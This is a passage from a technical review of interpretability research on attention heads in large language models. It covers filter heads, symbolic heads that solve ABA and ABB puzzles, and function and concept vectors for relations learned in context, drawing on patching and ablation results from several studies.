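When the question comes last, changing the request from "fruit" to "animal" changes a filter head's query but not its weights or the rest of the procedure. Head 35.19 therefore selects items that match whichever concept the prompt requests, and is not specific to fruit. This is the compound case from the beginning, in which a general operation takes a concept as its input.

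Every attention head takes dot products and applies softmax, so what distinguishes filter heads is their matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which align "fruit" as a request at the colon with "is a fruit" as a fact stored at "peach". Training could have produced one mapping that serves all such properties, or separate correspondences for fruit, vehicles, actors and so on that happen to share a head. In the second case, the selection would be general only in that it covers many properties, each through its own learned correspondence.

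One experiment supports a shared mapping. Sen Sharma and colleagues split each head's combined query-key matrix into components, using the same kind of decomposition as Merullo and colleagues, and trained a mask to keep only the components that matter for object categories. Patching just these components in the filter heads gave a causality score of 0.766 for objects and 0.752 for professions. Components chosen for fruit and vehicles should have done much worse on professions if "actor" had its own entry in a separate part of the matrix.

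A prompt could also define a made-up word, such as "blick" for anything that fits in a pocket, then list some objects and ask for the blick. The model cannot have learned an entry for that word in training. If the query from this prompt selected small objects in a new list without the definition, the mapping would have to be more than a collection of familiar categories.

### Why rhyme fails

The filter heads are not completely general, because they do not work for every property. They score 0.041 on rhymes, even though the test used only questions that Llama-70B answers correctly. They also do not show their usual attention pattern for requests about the number of letters in a word or alphabetical order. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the heads work on meanings.

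The model probably has information about sound. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) studied Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller relative, in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*. A linear probe on the embeddings of single-token words identified the right speech sounds for about 96% of them, compared with 42% for random embeddings. When the researchers changed the part of the embedding that encodes a word's vowel, the smaller model tended to suggest rhymes with the new vowel.

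McLaughlin and colleagues also found a head, 12.13, that attends to the word to be rhymed and carries information about its sound to the end of the prompt. In a patching experiment, it had an effect of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for the next best component. The head helps the model produce a rhyme rather than pick one from a list, so it is not a filter for sounds. But the result makes it plausible that Llama-70B stores how "blue" sounds and that filter heads do not read this information. The rhyme head in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows that attention can match words by sound, at least in another model.

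The rhyme test also differs from the others in how it describes the target. "Find the fruit" names a category, while "Which of these words rhymes with glue?" names another word and a relation to it. The filter heads might perform poorly because of the relation rather than the sound. Asking which word is closest in meaning to "glue" would separate the two explanations. If the heads performed well on that question, the case that they can select only by meaning would be much stronger.

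### Why counting needs more than a filter

Counting the fruits in a list also depends on what the items mean, so the limit to meanings cannot explain why removing filter heads leaves counting mostly intact. A likelier reason is that an attention head outputs a weighted average, and averages are bad at conveying quantity. Suppose that in a list of five items a head gives each fruit a score of 3 and everything else 0. With *k* fruits, the total weight on fruit is

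$$\frac{k\,e^{3}}{k\,e^{3}+(5-k)}$$

which is 0.83 for one fruit, 0.93 for two and 0.97 for three. The head attends almost entirely to fruit in every case, and its output changes less with each one added. That is ideal for selecting a fruit and nearly useless for distinguishing three from four.

The transfer between tasks fits this account. Heads that the mask selected for counting partly worked on the selection tasks, but heads selected for those tasks failed on counting. Sen Sharma and colleagues infer that counting uses part of the same filtering mechanism and adds a step, which they did not identify. Llama-70B is also much worse at counting, with 67% of prompts correct compared with 99% for selecting one item.

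In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records of one kind scattered through a long text. When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B answered without writing out any reasoning, some heads attended from the answer position to most of those records at once. Removing these heads changed the count by an average of 54.5% of the true number in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads from the same layers.

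So counting can depend heavily on heads that gather the matching items, which seems at odds with the 89.8% accuracy that Llama-70B kept. But the two studies chose their heads by different criteria, and Llama-70B had only a short list to process. Llama-70B may also have kept a running count as it read, in which case it would lose less accuracy when its filter heads stopped working. Shan and colleagues found that the residual vector at the end of each record roughly encodes how many records have come before it, and that these encodings look similar without the instructions at the start of the prompt.

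The tally is too imprecise for large numbers. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, median accuracy across twelve groups of models fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. The models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning and listed the records one at a time. Their attention then moved from one record to the next, so the task became a series of selections instead of a single count.

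## Heads that follow an abstract pattern such as ABA

A filter head can select "peach" only because the model has learned what a peach is. In a puzzle such as "iac, ilege, iac; ptest, yi, ptest; ks, ixe, …", the items are arbitrary pieces of words, so knowledge of them doesn't help. The answer is "ks" because the third item in each group repeats the first. Gary Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on such patterns in 1999, and cognitive scientists have used such puzzles to argue that people process abstract symbols.

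*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1 70B on such puzzles. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, all following either ABA or ABB. The examples in a prompt shared no tokens. The model answered correctly 95% of the time. An ordinary induction head would not be enough, because the prompt ends with a separator, so the head would copy whatever followed earlier separators, such as "ptest".

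### Three proposed stages

Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head solve the puzzle in turn.

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, work at the third item of each complete example. They attend to the earlier item that matches it and record which of the two it was, without recording the token.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third items of the complete examples, collect what the first kind of head recorded there, and predict the role of the missing item: A or B.
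3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, use the predicted role to attend to the right item in the unfinished example, and copy its token.

The first stage needs an unusual kind of head. What an attention head writes normally depends on the content of the position it attends to. Here the value would have to depend only on an item's place in its example. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are fixed vectors for the first and second place, the head's output at the third item is

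$$a_3\approx w_1s_1+w_2s_2$$

leaving out all other positions. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ come from comparing tokens, so $w_1$ is close to 1 under the rule ABA and $w_2$ is close to 1 under ABB. The output is therefore about $s_1$ or $s_2$, whatever the tokens are. These two vectors are what Yang and colleagues call the symbols A and B. They took the idea from the Abstractor, a modified transformer whose designers built this separation into the architecture. Llama would have had to learn it.

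### The same token in two roles

To find heads that carry a role and not a token, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts like this one:

| Rule | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac, ilege, iac | ptest, yi, ptest | ks, ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege, iac, iac | yi, ptest, ptest | ixe, ks | ks |

Both prompts have "iac" and "ptest" as third items and "ks" as the answer. But "iac" has role A in the first prompt, where it repeats the first item, and role B in the second, where it repeats the second item.

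The researchers copy a head's outputs at the third items of the ABB prompt to the same positions in the ABA prompt. If the outputs encode only tokens, this patch should have no effect, because both prompts have the same tokens at those positions. If the outputs encode roles, the later layers should process the examples as ABB, and the model should complete "ks, ixe" with "ixe". Since "ixe" is not the answer to either prompt, the patch cannot have copied it from the ABB prompt.

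With ℓ standing for a token's logit, the *causal mediation score* measures how far the patch moves the model towards the predicted answer:

$$s=\big[\ell(\text{ixe})-\ell(\text{ks})\big]_{\text{patched}}-\big[\ell(\text{ixe})-\ell(\text{ks})\big]_{\text{unpatched}}$$

Patching the same pair at the end of the prompt identifies symbolic induction heads. Finding retrieval heads requires a different pair, in which both prompts follow ABA but one ends in "ks, ixe" and the other in "ixe, ks". The answer has the same role in both prompts but is a different token, so patching a head should change the model's answer only if that head carries the token.

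Yang and colleagues averaged the scores over both rules and kept the heads that passed a strict significance test. A small share of the model's 5,120 heads passed each test, and they appeared in the predicted order from early to late layers. The strongest heads scored roughly 0.5 to 1.2. A score of 1.2 corresponds to multiplying the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 3.3, so even the strongest head has only a partial effect on its own.

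Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, patched whole groups of heads and measured accuracy. Gemma 2-2B completes 17% of ABA prompts correctly after one example and 99% after ten. Wessel took the outputs of 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads from ten-example prompts and inserted them into prompts with two items and no examples. The share of answers that followed ABA rose from 1% to 56%, while patching random heads had no effect. When the outputs came from ABB prompts, the model tended to repeat the second item instead.

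Both prompts had the same two items to complete, so the retrieval heads could have supplied the answer directly. On their own, these heads raised accuracy to 18% for ABA and 43% for ABB, which is only part of the effect. A cleaner experiment patched only the symbolic induction heads, from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt that shared no tokens with it. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on ABA rose from 60% to 83%, the same rise as when the tokens matched. Changing the tokens reduced the effect to 69% of its size in Gemma and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. In these two smaller models, the heads seem to mix the role with information about particular tokens.

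### What the heads attend to and encode

The attention patterns in Llama-3.1 70B largely match the proposal. Symbol abstraction heads attend from the third item to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB. Symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the third items of the complete examples. Retrieval heads attend to whichever item of the unfinished example the model is about to repeat. The first two patterns are sharper for the second example than for the first.

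Yang and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis. They built four prompts from each of 40 sets of tokens, so that the same token appeared in both roles. They then correlated the similarities between a head's vectors with two predictions, that vectors with the same role are alike and that vectors with the same token are alike. Each cell gives the role correlation, then the token correlation.

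| Kind of head | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | tested separately | tested separately | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.35 |

The outputs change from encoding roles to encoding tokens between the second and third stages, as the proposal predicts. The keys of the symbol abstraction heads fit the proposal less well. They should encode tokens, which the heads have to compare, but they more closely resemble the prediction for roles. Yang and colleagues measured these keys at the first two items of an example, where the first item is always A and the second is always B, so a key that encoded only position would look like one that encoded a role.

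The outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain some information about tokens. To check whether they also encode roles, the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish A from B and tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The probe was right more than 98% of the time for both kinds of head. The role code also seems to matter for the answer, since the outputs of symbolic induction heads matched the role prediction less well when the model was wrong (0.49) than when it was right (0.63).

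A symbolic induction head could find the third items in two ways. It could look for positions preceded by the right role, as an ordinary induction head looks for positions preceded by the right token, or it could look at the same position in each example. Yang and colleagues could not distinguish these methods using ABA and ABB, so they used the longer rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. Position in the example correlated with the queries at 0.63 and the keys at 0.73, while the preceding role correlated at only 0.33 and 0.29. These heads therefore retrieve roles but find them mostly by position, so despite their name they do not simply apply the ordinary induction rule to symbols instead of tokens.

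### Removing the heads and comparing them with others

When Yang and colleagues removed heads of any one of the three kinds, starting with the highest scores, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. The model therefore needs all three kinds for this task. Yang and colleagues did not measure the model's performance on other tasks as they removed heads, so the experiment does not show that the heads are specialised for abstract patterns.

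A head's score for symbolic induction barely correlates (*r* = 0.11) with its prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens, the usual test for ordinary induction heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic and ordinary induction heads are separate sets. A few of the thousands of heads could still do both, but the weak correlation rules out the possibility that symbolic induction heads are simply ordinary induction heads.

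The correlation with function-vector heads is much higher, at 0.86. These heads' outputs do the most to restore the right answer when the examples in a prompt are scrambled. Researchers usually measure this effect at the end of the prompt. When Yang and colleagues measured it at the third items instead, it correlated with symbol abstraction (0.47) but not with symbolic induction (0.06). They suggest that the model first works out the task within each example and then combines the results.

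Wessel tested this connection by intervening on Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector for ABA to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. With the retrieval heads disabled, accuracy with the same vector was only 13%. With the symbolic induction heads disabled, it was still 65% for ABA, and the corresponding vector for ABB worked as well as before. So the vector can largely replace the second stage, but the model still needs the third to turn a role into a token. However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25. At its natural strength, it raised accuracy to just 2%, so the experiment shows only what an amplified signal can do.

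The three stages appear in several models. Yang and colleagues tested 13 models and found all three kinds of head in the nine from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. These nine solved the puzzles almost perfectly when given ten examples. The other four, all GPT-2 models, did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads.

### Networks trained only on patterns

Pretrained models are trained on so much text that it is hard to tell why they developed these heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained networks from scratch on the puzzles alone, varying the training data to find out when a role code appears. (Taylor Webb also worked on the Llama study.) In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) had already found that a model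 with only two layers can learn an abstract template from such training.

The main network had the same 12-layer design as GPT-2 small. Each five-token prompt contained one complete example and the first two items of the next. Three heads in the first layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads. They attended from the third item to the one it repeated, and their outputs were similar for prompts with the same rule, even when the tokens differed.

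To measure whether a network relies on such a code, Li and Webb swapped the roles directly. At the third token, they averaged the residual vector over 1,000 ABA prompts to get $\hat e_A$ and over 1,000 ABB prompts to get $\hat e_B$. They used the same tokens for both rules, so the difference between the averages should contain only the role. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the vector *z* at that token in every layer at once:

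$$z\leftarrow z-\hat e_A+\hat e_B$$

The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires. A high flip rate means that one averaged vector works for tokens that were not used to compute it.

| What varied in the training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Number of different prompts: 200, then 100,000 | Near 0%, then 100% |
| Share of tokens restricted to one role: none, then all | 98%, then near 0% |
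| Vocabulary: 50 tokens, 100, then 500 or more | 0%, 5%, then close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens: 2, then 10 | 5%, then 95% |

The first row is the least informative because networks trained on very few prompts did not solve any new puzzles. They had no general solution for the intervention to change.

The second row is more revealing because all of these networks solved new puzzles of the kind they trained on. If a token only ever plays role A in training, a network can identify the rule as ABA by finding that token in third place, without comparing it with the first item. When Li and Webb swapped the roles at test time, networks trained this way on 100 tokens failed, as expected if they had learned that shortcut. Networks with larger vocabularies passed this test even when every training token had a fixed role. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) similarly reports that transformers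 develop symbolic strategies when tokens have no fixed meaning from one problem to the next.

Vocabulary size may matter because it determines how many pairs of tokens a network has to learn to compare. With 50 tokens there are 2,450 ordered pairs, so a network could learn what to do for each pair separately. With 10,000 tokens there are about 100 million pairs, far more than the 2 million training prompts could cover. The result for the number of rules is harder to interpret because the set of ten rules used five-item patterns (ABABA, for example) and the set of two used three-item patterns, so the longer patterns could have contributed to the difference.

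Li and Webb measured these flip rates when each network first became accurate. When they kept training the networks with 50 or 100 tokens, accuracy stayed the same but the flip rate later rose sharply. This resembles grokking, in which a network finds a general solution long after it has fitted its training data. With 50 tokens, the rise came after about 6.5 times as many training steps as the network had needed to become accurate. A much smaller network, with two layers of two heads each, had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate, apparently because it lacked the capacity for the earlier solution.

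Li and Webb describe the earlier solution as statistical but did not trace how it works. In these runs no token predicted its role, so it is unclear which statistics the network would have used. A low flip rate shows that swapping the averages fails, perhaps because the network has no code for roles, or because its code differs from token to token.

#### The same signature without attention

Li and Webb also changed the architecture. Flip rates reached 100% when a transformer had to use the same matrix for queries, keys and values, and about 90% when a small network replaced the dot product of query and key. They then removed attention and trained a plain network that received all five tokens at once. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to solve the puzzles.

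This result limits what a role swap can show about attention heads. A high flip rate is evidence that a network encodes the rule separately from the tokens, but a network with no attention heads can also encode it that way. Claims about particular heads need evidence from experiments that change those heads, such as the patching in Llama.

#### A different second stage

Li and Webb found that the trained transformers apply the rule by rotating the residual stream at the final position, and that they did not develop symbolic induction or retrieval heads. The network keeps the two items of the unfinished example in separate sets of directions, and its output layer uses only one of the sets. The middle layers rotate the vector to swap the two items between these sets under one rule, and do not rotate it under the other.

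Li and Webb trained a probe to identify the answer in ABA prompts, where it is the first token of the unfinished example, and then tested the probe on ABB prompts, where the answer is the second token. The unfinished example always contained the same two tokens, in either order. On ABB prompts, the probe still identified the first token in the first five layers, but it identified the correct answer in the last five. This is evidence that the network represents the order of the two tokens early on and the answer later.

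Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads appear only when training includes more rules and more uncertainty about which one applies. Using a single example per prompt probably doesn't fully explain their absence, since Wessel found all three stages in pretrained models after one example. So far, the experiments explain when the first stage develops but little about the origin of the other two, which include the heads most closely tied to function vectors.

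### Symbols or positions?

Yang and colleagues call the roles symbols because the code for A is the same whichever token fills the role, and because it works as a pointer, stored in one place and used to fetch a token from another. They regard the results as evidence against the view that language models merely approximate the statistics of their training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, adopts this interpretation and describes the mechanism as a learned form of "variable binding and symbol manipulation".

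Generic sequence processing can also explain these heads. They compare two tokens, record the position of the match, look at the corresponding position in other examples, and fetch the token from the recorded position in the unfinished example. Each step uses only position and matching. "A" means only "the first item", and Wessel describes the task as "essentially a 3-column table with a copy operation".

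The two criteria that Yang and colleagues use do not distinguish abstract concepts from generic sequence processing, because a position code meets both. The vectors that Zhou used to move a model from the first fact in a list to the second also worked for different words and caused the model to fetch content stored elsewhere. The ABA circuit arguably does more than index a list, since it has to infer from examples which position to copy. "Same as the first item" also holds when every token changes, which is part of what the abstract-concept interpretation requires. To that extent, the disagreement is about the meaning of "symbol" rather than what the heads do.

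Part of the question is empirical, though. In every identity rule that Yang and colleagues used, each role has fixed places. A different test could use examples with three items, two of them identical, followed by another copy of the duplicated item: "iac, iac, ilege, iac", then "yi, ptest, ptest, ptest", then "ks, ixe, ks, …". The duplicated item's positions change between examples, so a pointer to a fixed place would fail. If a head's output from such a prompt made the model choose the duplicated item wherever it stood, the head would encode a relation rather than a place. The sequence reading would still be correct, because the relation doesn't depend on what the items mean, but "role" would describe it better than "first" or "second".

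In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection. They tested the Pythia models on patterns of random tokens. In one task, each example lists some tokens and then repeats the one at a fixed position, much like ABA. The models could follow such patterns, which they are unlikely to have memorised, but did worse when the tokens were rarer, whereas an exact symbolic rule would work equally well for any token. They conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is more than memorisation but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

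They direct this argument at Olsson and colleagues' account of induction heads, and it applies less directly to the circuit in Llama. A model may have poor vectors for rare tokens because it seldom saw them in training. It could then fail to recognise a match, or to produce the answer, even if the heads that carry the rule worked perfectly. Patching roles between prompts with common and rare tokens would show which part fails. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely implements the three stages approximately than exactly, and they compared the traces of token information to the way content affects human reasoning. The partial transfer that Wessel found in Gemma and Qwen also points to an approximation.

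Yang and colleagues also looked for the three stages in tasks where the relation is not simple repetition. In one, the model is given "[i j k] [i j l]" and has to advance the last letter of a new group in the same way. All three kinds of head appeared, and the MLPs had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. The heads seem to retrieve the right letter and the MLPs to replace it with the next one, much as Lan and colleagues found for numbers and months. In Gemma, Wessel found that the top symbolic induction head and the top retrieval head are the same in this task as in ABA, though the top abstraction heads differ. These two heads are therefore not specific to one layout, which counts against the surface reading.

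The other task uses synonyms and antonyms, so the relation depends on meaning. "Lazy : idle" and "energetic : idle" end in the same word, but the first pair are synonyms and the second are antonyms. Yang and colleagues again found heads at all three stages, but symbol abstraction scores were several times lower than for ABA. Symbolic induction scores for ABA and ABB correlate at 0.54 across heads, so many of the same heads handle both rules. For synonyms and antonyms the correlation is −0.63, meaning that heads with high scores for one relation tended to have low scores for the other. A single set of general-purpose heads would not produce this negative correlation, so heads seem to specialise when the relation is one of meaning.

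## Heads that carry a task learned from examples

Given the examples "hot: cold" and "big: small" and then the word "clean", a language model will usually answer "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. This is in-context learning, in which a model does a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. The ABA puzzles also involve in-context learning, but their answers are in the prompt and depend only on how the items are arranged. "Dirty" isn't in the prompt, so the model has to work out the relation "opposite of" and apply it to "clean". The heads that carry this relation to the end of the prompt might carry an abstract concept or something tied to the wording and layout of the examples.

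### Building a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for such heads in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token over many prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small", and scored each head by its patching effect on the right answer. They averaged the scores over all tasks, took the set $\mathcal A$ of top-scoring heads (ten in GPT-J, the smallest model), and added up the average outputs of these heads on task *t*:

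$$v_t=\sum_{h\in\mathcal A}\bar a_h^{\,t}$$

This sum is the *function vector* for the task. The same heads serve every task, and only their outputs change.

Adding the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, can make a model do the task without examples. Over six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The tests used only words that the model handles correctly when given ten examples, so the figures measure how much of that ability the vector restores.

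The vectors also worked in prompts that looked quite different. In 20 other templates without examples, they raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6% to 40%. When an ordinary sentence began "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym 53% of the time with the antonym vector and 2% without it. The vector for translation into French sometimes made the model continue the whole sentence in French. Todd and colleagues took these results as evidence that the vectors represent the task itself, because vectors that stored only the layout of the examples should have failed in these settings.

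Function vectors seem to do more than make certain words more likely. When Todd and colleagues decoded the vector for plurals directly into words, they got plural nouns, and the vector for capital cities gave names of capitals. They then constructed new vectors that decoded to the same top 100 words with the same relative probabilities. For antonyms, accuracy with the new vector was 5%, compared with 48% for the original. Function vectors also had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger later computation instead of promoting the answer directly.

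Some function vectors combine a place in a list with a relation of meaning. Todd and colleagues built a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list" from three others:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}}\approx v_{\text{last, copy}}+v_{\text{first, capital}}-v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

GPT-J did this task correctly 60% of the time with the combined vector, compared with 32% when given ten examples. The combined vectors for giving the last word's antonym or French translation worked only 6–7% of the time, so position and relation can be separated for some tasks but not others.

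This evidence for an abstract task concept is incomplete because the 20 templates changed the labels and punctuation around the examples, but every example was still an input followed by its output. The results therefore rule out dependence on one exact template, but not on a broader format. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found signs of such dependence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where function vectors from instructions and from examples came from partly different heads, even for the same tasks.

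The choice of heads also depends on the method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects the heads whose outputs on a task differ most from their average on general text. It does not test how these heads affect the model's answer.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. An induction head would often do the same, because the prompt ends with the separator that comes before each of those answers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) scored heads on both behaviors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and compared the top 2% on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5–15% in the others. But the scores were correlated, and in most models function-vector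 heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, while induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

This correlation can make induction heads look more important than they are. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they removed random heads. But in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did much more damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

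Olsson and colleagues had linked induction heads to in-context learning using a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads affect this measure more than function-vector heads do in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrinks as models get larger. The two measures test different abilities, because a long text contains many names and phrases that a model can copy, whereas it cannot copy "dirty" from the prompt.

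The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector scores began to rise slowly at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that learning induction may help heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may be polysemantic, combining induction with other behaviours that gradually lower the measured induction score. The second explanation fits less well with the damage from removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

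Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea by changing the training objective of a billion-parameter model. They excluded every token that the induction rule could predict correctly, about 32% of the tokens. The model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences. A control model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, copied almost as well as the ordinary model, at least early in training.

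Function-vector heads still developed in the model trained with less copying, and they still mattered for its performance. That model averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 tasks that require generating an answer, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When no example had the same answer as the test question, it did better than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads can therefore develop without strong induction. But the altered model still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment does not rule out a smaller role for induction.

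Copying alone cannot explain how function-vector heads contribute to an antonym such as "dirty". But these heads do not seem to handle only relations of meaning, since Yang and colleagues found that heads with high function-vector scores also tend to be symbolic induction heads in ABA puzzles. For tasks such as antonyms, the question is whether the heads carry the same information when the format changes.

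### One relation in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues tested this with their set of 1,050 prompts in Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). The seven relations were antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in open-ended prompts in English, in open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and in English multiple-choice questions.

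The researchers ranked every head in two ways. The first ranking used the same kind of patching effect as Todd and colleagues, averaged over all relations and formats. The sum of the top heads' outputs is a function vector. The second ranking used representational similarity analysis to find heads whose outputs group by relation across formats. The sum of these heads' outputs is a *concept vector*, so we can call them concept-vector heads. They are defined differently from concept induction heads, which copy whole words.

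The two methods selected almost entirely different heads. The table shows how many heads the two rankings shared, with the overlap expected by chance in brackets. This expected overlap is $K^2/N$ when each method picks *K* of a model's *N* heads at random.

| Model | Shared in the top 10 | Shared in the top 50 | Shared in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 (0.1) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
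| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 (0.1) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 (0.02) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

The heads that rank highest for causal effect are clearly different from those that rank highest for encoding a relation across formats. But further down the rankings, the overlap is about three times what is expected by chance in three of the models and over six times in the fourth. A head that encodes a relation across formats is therefore more likely than average to rank high for causal effect. The lower ranks are less reliable, because most heads have a patching effect close to zero and small errors could change their order.

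In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same question type were very similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, even when the relations differed. Function vectors for the same relation had a similarity close to zero when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors instead grouped mainly by relation, but kept some information about format.

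Opiełka and colleagues found that the function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts required a word, as the other prompts did, instead of a letter. The type of answer therefore does not fully explain the grouping. The researchers also examined three heads that were among the ten most effective in every format. Within the multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads grouped by relation, but for any one relation they were nearly orthogonal to the outputs from open-ended prompts. These heads therefore encode the relation in a form that depends on the format.

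### Steering the answer to "salty"

To find out what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues gave the models prompts that mixed two tasks. One prompt had three English words with their opposites, then two English words with their French translations, and finally "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B usually followed the more recent examples. It gave a 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of the French word *salé*, and only 2% to the opposite, "sweet".

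The researchers then added an antonym vector *v* to the residual stream at the last token:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

For this model, they used five heads and a strength of α = 10. The table shows the two tokens that gained most from each vector, with the gains in percentage points.

| Prompts that supplied the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
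| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| English multiple choice | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" look like the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts seems to encode something like "give the opposite, in French". The function vector from multiple-choice prompts promotes an opening bracket, which comes just before the answer letter in those prompts. The concept vector promotes "sweet" in all three cases.

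A concept vector for antonyms could still encode the language as well as the relation, as in "give the opposite, in English". To test this, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish to English. Concept vectors from English antonym prompts made the model more likely to answer with the Spanish antonym, such as *muerto* (dead) for *vivo* (alive). The model seems to get the relation from the vector and the language from the prompt.

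Across the seven relations, function vectors usually had a larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors had a smaller but more consistent effect when the formats differed. Concept vectors did almost nothing in prompts without examples, so they seem able only to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests. The researchers chose the strength and number of heads using antonym prompts, which makes "salty" a favourable example.

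Another experiment shows that function-vector heads carry more than format information, such as the bracket, when they process multiple-choice questions. Opiełka and colleagues took each head's average output from multiple-choice prompts and patched it into open-ended English prompts with scrambled examples. The most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. When the output came from French prompts, the largest gain was 0.41. Three or four of the five most effective heads in these tests were among the top five function-vector heads, and none was among the top five concept-vector heads.

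The function-vector heads therefore carry usable information about the relation from one format to another, even though their outputs in the two formats are nearly orthogonal. Later layers can evidently use both versions. The transfer is uneven, since patching from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer by at most 0.02. These heads convey a relation, but in a form suited to a particular format, so neither the concept reading nor the surface reading describes them well.

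#### Relations without a shared code

Not every relation has a concept vector that works across formats. In the earlier study *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for vectors in Llama 3.1 that represent "previous" and "next" across tasks. One task asked for the next item in a familiar series, such as Tuesday after Monday. Two others asked for the item after a star in a row of letters or words. The vectors grouped by familiar series or by type of item, not by "previous" and "next".

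"Next" has two senses in these tasks. Tuesday follows Monday in the calendar, while the item after the star is next only in that prompt. A model could have both concepts and represent them differently. But the letter and word versions of the star task require the same operation, so the two senses can't explain why those versions also failed to group together.

The same study found that concept vectors can encode the right relation even when the model gives the wrong answer. One explanation is that concept-vector heads detect the relation and function-vector heads use it. Opiełka and colleagues also suggest that the concept-vector heads may be a backup that the model seldom needs. If so, removing them should do little harm while the function-vector heads still work.

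### How much the model needs concept-vector heads

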